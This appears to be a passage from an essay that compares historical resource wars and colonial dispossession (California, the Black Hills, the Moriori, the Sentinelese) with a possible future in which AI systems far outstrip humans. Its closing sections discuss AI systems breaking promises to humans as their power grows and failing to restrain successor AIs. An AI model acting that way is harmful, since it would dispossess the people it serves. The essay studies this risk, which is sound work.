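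Saddam had been warning of an Israeli attack for months before the invasion, and Israeli military intelligence also concluded that he really believed in a plot. This suggests that he did not call the invasion self-defence only to justify it afterwards. Colgan still thinks oil was a strong motive, and notes that Iraqi troops later briefly entered an oil-rich part of Saudi Arabia. The two motives are hard to separate, because Saddam saw low oil prices as part of the attack on him, and Kuwait's money and oil would have eased his fears as well as his debts.

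Iraq's invasion of Kuwait failed for some of the reasons Meierding gives. The United Nations imposed sanctions, and a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out within seven months. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they withdrew.

### Conflicts since 2022

Russia gained control of coal, farmland and mineral deposits when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but Vladimir Putin justified the war mainly by denying that Ukraine was a separate nation and objecting to NATO's expansion. Russia was already the world's largest exporter of gas. In Lawfare's *Oil Wars in Myth and Reality, with Emily Meierding*, Meierding argues that the invasion probably had very little to do with oil and gas.

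Minerals have had a larger role in the conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. In April 2024, the rebel group M23 captured Rubaya, one of the world's largest sources of coltan, an ore needed for electronics. UN experts reported that M23 was collecting about $800,000 a month in taxes there and that Rwanda supported the group with troops. The Congolese government accuses Rwanda of fighting to steal its minerals. Rwanda denies this and says it is defending itself against a hostile militia. The minerals clearly help pay for the war, but they cannot fully explain it, because it also involves ethnic tensions and grievances that go back to the Rwandan genocide.

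Venezuela's dispute with Guyana has so far remained an oil spat. Venezuela has long claimed Essequibo, which makes up about two-thirds of Guyana, and it pressed the claim harder after ExxonMobil found oil off the coast in 2015. In December 2023, Venezuela held a referendum on annexing the region. Less than two weeks later, the two countries promised not to use force against each other. Meierding thinks Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, had earlier raised the issue partly to distract people from the country's economic collapse.

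The United States came closer to naming oil as a reason for using force in January 2026, when its troops attacked Caracas and captured Maduro. American officials accused him of drug trafficking, but President Donald Trump also said that Venezuela had stolen American oil assets and that American companies would rebuild its oil industry. Scarcity hardly explains the attack, since the United States was already the world's largest oil producer. Within a week, the head of ExxonMobil told Trump that Venezuela was "uninvestable" under its existing laws.

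## What happened when one human group was far stronger

States that fought over land and oil could usually do each other serious harm. A more capable species might have little to fear from humans, so a closer parallel is what happened when one human group was far stronger than another. The physicist Stephen Hawking made this comparison in 2010, when he warned that a visit from aliens might turn out as badly for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans.

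### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly meant respect for property and promises. He thought that people with more than enough of everything would never have invented property, and that property breaks down in extreme want, when nobody blames a shipwrecked sailor for grabbing whatever will keep him alive. Rules about property belong to the conditions between these extremes, so scarcity is a reason to make rules as well as to fight.

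Hume thought justice also requires rough equality of power. He imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that it could not resist us, however badly we treated it. We would have a humane duty to treat these creatures gently, but they would have no property that we had to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume's justice, like Hobbes's way out of war, works only if each side has something to fear from the other.

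Hume's examples were animals, Native Americans and women. He wrote that Europeans' superiority had "tempted us to imagine" that they stood in the same position towards Native Americans as towards animals, and that they had then abandoned both justice and humanity. They were partly mistaken, since Native Americans fought back. The Europeans' conduct also suggests that compassion is a weak safeguard, because it failed along with justice. Women did better in Hume's account. Men acting together were strong enough to deny them all property, but women could usually break up that alliance through their ties to individual men.

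Many philosophers reject the idea that we owe the weak only kindness. Martha Nussbaum, for example, argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that we owe justice to animals and to people with severe disabilities, whether or not they can help or harm us. Even if Hume was wrong about this duty, he could still be right about how the strong tend to act.

### When settlers bought land and when they took it

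The United States bought much of its Native American land by treaty before buying gave way to fighting. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney tried to explain this change. In their account, settlers and tribes negotiate unless they would lose less by fighting.

It matters who pays for the fighting. Suppose settlers want a valley that is worth $100,000 to them. The tribe that owns it would sell for $30,000, and negotiating would cost another $5,000. The settlers could instead win the valley in a war that costs their side $80,000.

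| Share of the war's cost that settlers pay | Their gain from buying | Their gain from war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $65,000 | $20,000 | Buy |
| Half | $65,000 | $60,000 | Buy |
| A tenth | $65,000 | $92,000 | Fight |

The settlers prefer war once they pay less than about 44% of its cost. In the last row, other taxpayers spend $72,000 to make the settlers $27,000 better off. Split among a million taxpayers, the $72,000 is about seven cents each, which is too little to make them organise against the war. In *Trade or raid*, Candela and Geloso (2020) restate the model around this problem, in which a few people gain from violence and many share the cost.

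Fearon's explanation of war leaves out leaders who can make others bear the losses. American officials were familiar with this problem. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that a war for the sake of a few intruders on Native land would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He preferred to send soldiers against the intruders.

Before the Mexican War of 1846–1848, settlers who wanted land often had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Anderson and McChesney argue that a permanent army made it easier to pass this burden to others, and created officers whose careers depended on having wars to fight. They add that negotiation became harder as settlers moved west. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern tribes were mostly farmers whose neighbours recognised their land, while Plains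 peoples followed bison herds and found it harder to enforce their claims.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports Anderson's estimate that the Mexican War raised the number of battles by almost 11 a year and the Civil War by about 25.

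These jumps are weak evidence about the army's own effect, because other things changed at the same time. The Mexican War gave the United States a vast territory full of peoples it had never dealt with, and a carpenter found gold in California days before the peace treaty. After the Civil War, railways carried settlers onto the Plains. The end of treaties was also partly a change in what land acquisitions were called. American Indian magazine's *1871* counts about 368 ratified treaties before Congress stopped making them in 1871, but the government went on acquiring land through statutes and presidential orders, which a count of treaties leaves out.

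A treaty could also be a form of coercion, which a simple count of treaties and battles would not show. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the nation's land in the south-east, although the Cherokee government rejected the deal. The US Army then forced about 16,000 people to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

To measure coercion directly, the political scientist Arthur Spirling compared the wording of about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911 and ranked them from mild to harsh. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) reports that the terms became markedly harsher in the 1820s, a generation before the Mexican War, and that the end of formal treaties in 1871 made little difference. He concludes that particular institutions matter little to the weaker side once the stronger side has overwhelming power. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity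 of force*, a thesis that Anderson supervised, similarly found that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid for land.

The two explanations are compatible. Growing American power lowered the price that tribes could demand for their land, and the army made it easier for settlers to take land without paying. But Spirling's result is more worrying for a weaker party, because it implies that peace would not have secured good terms.

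### California, 1846–1873

About 150,000 Native people lived in California when the United States took it from Mexico. By the early 1870s, about 30,000 were left. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley used newspapers, letters and official reports to count between 9,492 and 16,094 Native people killed by outsiders from 1846 to 1873.

The discovery of gold drew the killers to California, where the non-Native population grew from about 14,000 in 1848 to 380,000 in 1860. In 1851 federal agents signed 18 treaties under which Native nations would give up 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties in secret, so the nations lost the land and got nothing for it. California senator John Weller explained that miners would invade the reservations anyway, and that "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

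California fits poorly with the theory that a standing army caused the violence. In Madley's lower count, vigilantes and other private citizens did about two-thirds of the killing. They could attack with little risk because most Native communities were small and had few guns, and courts would not hear Native testimony against white defendants. But the state also spent about $1.5 million on militia campaigns, and Congress repaid much of it.

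Historians dispute the number of killings. In the 1940s the physiologist Sherburne Cook estimated about 4,500. Gary Clayton Anderson, who calls the events ethnic cleansing rather than genocide, puts the total at no more than 2,000. Militias may have exaggerated their victories, and many killings in remote places probably left no record. The starting population of 150,000 is also an estimate. Nobody seriously disputes that the population collapsed or that settlers committed many massacres.

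Gold drew many outsiders, but Native people competed with miners mainly for the surrounding land and rivers, not for the gold itself. Mining filled salmon streams with silt, and cattle and pigs ate the acorns and seeds that Native people stored for winter. When displacement left people hungry and they killed the cattle, settlers killed Native people in reprisal.

### The Black Hills

In 1868 the United States promised the Lakota, the western Sioux, a reservation covering the western half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. The Lakota had a strong bargaining position because they and their allies had just forced the army to abandon three forts. The treaty barred unauthorised outsiders from the reservation and required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men for any later sale of the land to be valid.

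An army expedition led by George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and miners rushed in. The army removed some of them at first. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, which the Lakota refused. President Ulysses Grant then quietly stopped keeping miners out, and the government ordered all Lakota living away from the reservation's agencies to report to them by the end of January 1876. In the war that followed, the Lakota and their allies destroyed Custer's force that June, but they could not replace their losses as the army could.

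By then the Plains peoples could not feed themselves either, because commercial hunters were wiping out the bison they lived on. A strongly anti-government article from the Independent Institute says that a hide could fetch $3.50 and that one hunter might kill more than a hundred animals in a day. It also claims that the army encouraged the slaughter to starve the Plains peoples. Generals welcomed the result, though profit alone might have led hunters to destroy herds that nobody owned.

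Many Lakota now depended on government rations, and in August 1876 Congress voted to cut off the rations unless the Lakota gave up the Black Hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land in 1877. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains cites this surrender as a notable example of consent obtained through fraud and duress.

The United States broke its promise because the value of the land and the balance of power both changed after the treaty, which makes the seizure a clear example of a commitment problem. Unclear ownership cannot explain it, since the treaty set out the boundaries and the rules for any sale. The United States was not the first stronger group to take the region, as the Lakota had pushed out the Kiowa and other peoples within the previous century.

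In 1980 the US Supreme Court recognised the wrong and upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's estimated value in 1877, plus interest that brought the total to more than $100 million. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land back.

### The Moriori

The Moriori descended from Polynesians who settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, some 500 years ago. A law they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku forbade killing and required fights to stop at first blood.

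In late 1835, a ship carried about 900 Māori of the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes to the Chatham Islands in two voyages. They brought guns, clubs and axes. They had lost their homelands in wars that muskets had made far deadlier, and had heard that the islands had plenty of food and peaceful inhabitants. About 1,700 Moriori lived there. At a council, some of the younger Moriori men wanted to fight, but the elders held to Nunuku's law against killing, and the Moriori decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers attacked before the Moriori could make the offer, killing about 300 of them and enslaving the rest.

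Moriori elders later listed 1,561 people who had died by 1863. About 100 remained. In 1870 a New Zealand court awarded more than 97% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga by right of conquest, although most of them had already returned to the mainland. Moriori descendants live on the islands and on the mainland today and reached a settlement with the government in 2020.

The attackers and the Moriori shared Polynesian ancestry, so ancestry does not explain why the attackers were stronger. They were outnumbered nearly two to one, but they had better weapons, recent experience of war and no rule against killing. Scarcity explains why they left home but not why they killed, because they brought tonnes of seed potatoes and the Moriori were ready to share. They attacked to establish ownership under their own customs, and perhaps also to prevent anyone from challenging it.

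### Killing, disease and hunger

Direct killing accounts for a minority of the losses in California and the Chathams:

| | California | Chatham Islands |
|---|---|---|
| Population before | about 150,000 (1846) | about 1,700 (1835) |
| Population after | about 30,000 (early 1870s) | about 100 (1860s) |
| People killed | 9,492 to 16,094 (Madley) | about 300 |
| Killings as a share of the decline | 8% to 13% | about 19% |

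If Gary Clayton Anderson's figure is right, killings made up less than 2% of the population decline in California. The decline also includes children who were never born because their parents had died, fled or lost their freedom, so these percentages are not shares of all deaths.

Disease caused a large share of the other deaths. Neither population had immunity to illnesses such as measles and influenza, and across the Americas these often spread before any fighting began. These deaths do not support the claim that competition turns into conflict, since the germs would have killed people even if the newcomers had not wanted any resources. But the deaths did make later conquest easier by weakening one side.

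Disease, violence and hunger are hard to separate. People hiding from militias cannot store food for the winter, and hungry people die of infections they might otherwise survive. Enslaved Moriori died of illness in conditions their captors imposed. In California, an 1850 law let settlers force Native people, including children, to work for them, and thousands of families were broken up. The loss of the bison did more than any battle to end the Lakota's independence.

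A machine species would cause accidental harm through things like waste heat rather than unfamiliar germs, and it might foresee that harm.

### Where the stronger side held back

French colonists known as Acadians lived beside the Mi'kmaq in what is now Atlantic Canada for more than a century with almost no violence. Candela and Geloso attribute this to the lack of an effective government. France and Britain passed the colony back and forth and sent little help, so Acadians who started a war would have had to fight and pay for it themselves. Both peoples also made decisions by near-unanimous agreement, so it was hard for a few land-hungry families to bring everyone else into a fight.

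The Acadians also avoided competing for land. They left the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq and instead used dykes to drain the coastal marshes. They bought furs from the Mi'kmaq, sold them cloth, tools and food, and often married them. Candela and Geloso don't think the fur trade alone kept the peace, because regions with more than 20 times as much fur trade had frequent wars.

In 1755 British forces began deporting the Acadians, whose farmland New Englanders wanted. The settlers who replaced the Acadians had government support and took over Mi'kmaq village sites for farms, mills and shipyards. Violence became common. The settlers eventually outnumbered the Mi'kmaq by more than 20 to 1, and the Mi'kmaq had to accept an inferior legal status.

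The Acadian case supports the idea that people fight less when they themselves would suffer the harm from fighting. It is weaker evidence that a much stronger group will hold back, because the Acadians were not much stronger. They had more people and weapons, but the Mi'kmaq knew the country better and could move quickly. Fur traders also needed living hunters. Where newcomers came to farm, they mostly needed land, and Native hunters' comparative advantage soon stopped protecting them.

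India's treatment of the Sentinelese is a better example of restraint by a far stronger group. Perhaps 50 to 200 Sentinelese live by hunting, fishing and gathering on North Sentinel Island, which belongs to India. In 1880 a British officer abducted six of them, two of whom soon died of illness. India sent parties with gifts from the 1960s to the 1990s, then largely stopped, partly for fear of spreading disease. It now bans outsiders from approaching. In 2018 islanders killed an American missionary who had landed there, and the police did not punish them or recover the body.

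North Sentinel covers about 60 square kilometres, or one part in 55,000 of India's land, and India leaves it to the hundred or so people who live there. Machines that controlled the Sun's output would give up a far smaller share of it to spare the Earth. Slight concern for the islanders has been enough to protect them, though the reefs around the coast and the lack of anything valuable to take have also helped.

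Peoples on more useful land have done worse, despite the same concern for their welfare. Britain colonised the nearby islands of the Great Andamanese in 1858, and their population fell from several thousand to about 50. On Great Nicobar, where a few hundred Shompen live largely apart from outsiders, India has approved a port, an airport and a new town on about 166 square kilometres. The Shompen have legal protections similar to those of the Sentinelese, but the site is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

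Elsewhere, the stronger side wanted people more than it wanted empty land. Britain ruled India for nearly two centuries without replacing its population, because its income came from taxing Indians and trading with them. British rule was still harsh, and millions died in famines, but the outcome differed from California's. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonisers kept the inhabitants when they wanted labour and tried to remove them when they wanted land. A species that could do all its own work would have more in common with the colonisers who wanted land.

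### How far the comparison with AI holds

The growing gap in power is the strongest part of the comparison. In 1790 Native nations could still defeat American armies, and the United States treated them as sovereign because war was too expensive. Eighty years later the American population had grown about tenfold, and the United States no longer made treaties with them. If AI systems became more capable every year, a promise they made while humans could still resist might likewise lose its value, and the gap might widen in years instead of generations.

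The colonial record also shows that a promise gives little protection when the side making it cannot control its own members. The federal government often meant to keep squatters off Native land. Congress authorised the army to remove squatters in 1807, but they gained votes as their numbers grew, and in 1841 Congress gave them a permanent right to buy the public land they had occupied. Similarly, an AI system that sincerely promised to leave humans their farmland might be unable to make other AI systems, or its own successors, keep that promise.

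In other respects humans are better placed than the Lakota or the Moriori. Settlers arrived with their own weapons and could call for help from their home country. AI systems start with no territory and run on computers that people own, in countries where people make the laws. Humans can also decide how many chips to build and how much control to hand over, whereas no Native nation could limit the number of ships leaving Europe. This advantage would shrink if people gave AI systems control of factories, power stations and weapons. AI systems also don't need farmland for food, so their needs overlap less with human needs than the needs of two farming peoples overlap with each other.

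Humans also have some say over what AI systems value, and train them on human writing. Nobody raised the settlers of California to care about the people whose land they took. Their culture had a great deal of writing about mercy and justice, but many settlers used it to justify what they did. An AI system may learn different things from the same writing depending on how its developers train it and what it stands to gain.

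A stronger group can harm a weaker one even when it sincerely wants to help. In 1881 the writer Helen Hunt Jackson sent every member of Congress a copy of *A Century of Dishonor*, her history of broken treaties. Many reformers who shared her anger supported the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided reservations into private plots, because they believed it would help Native people prosper as farmers. The government sold much of the remaining land, and Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. Birzer reports that Terry Anderson counts the act among the most damaging federal policies towards Native Americans, and blames officials who assumed they knew better than the people they governed.
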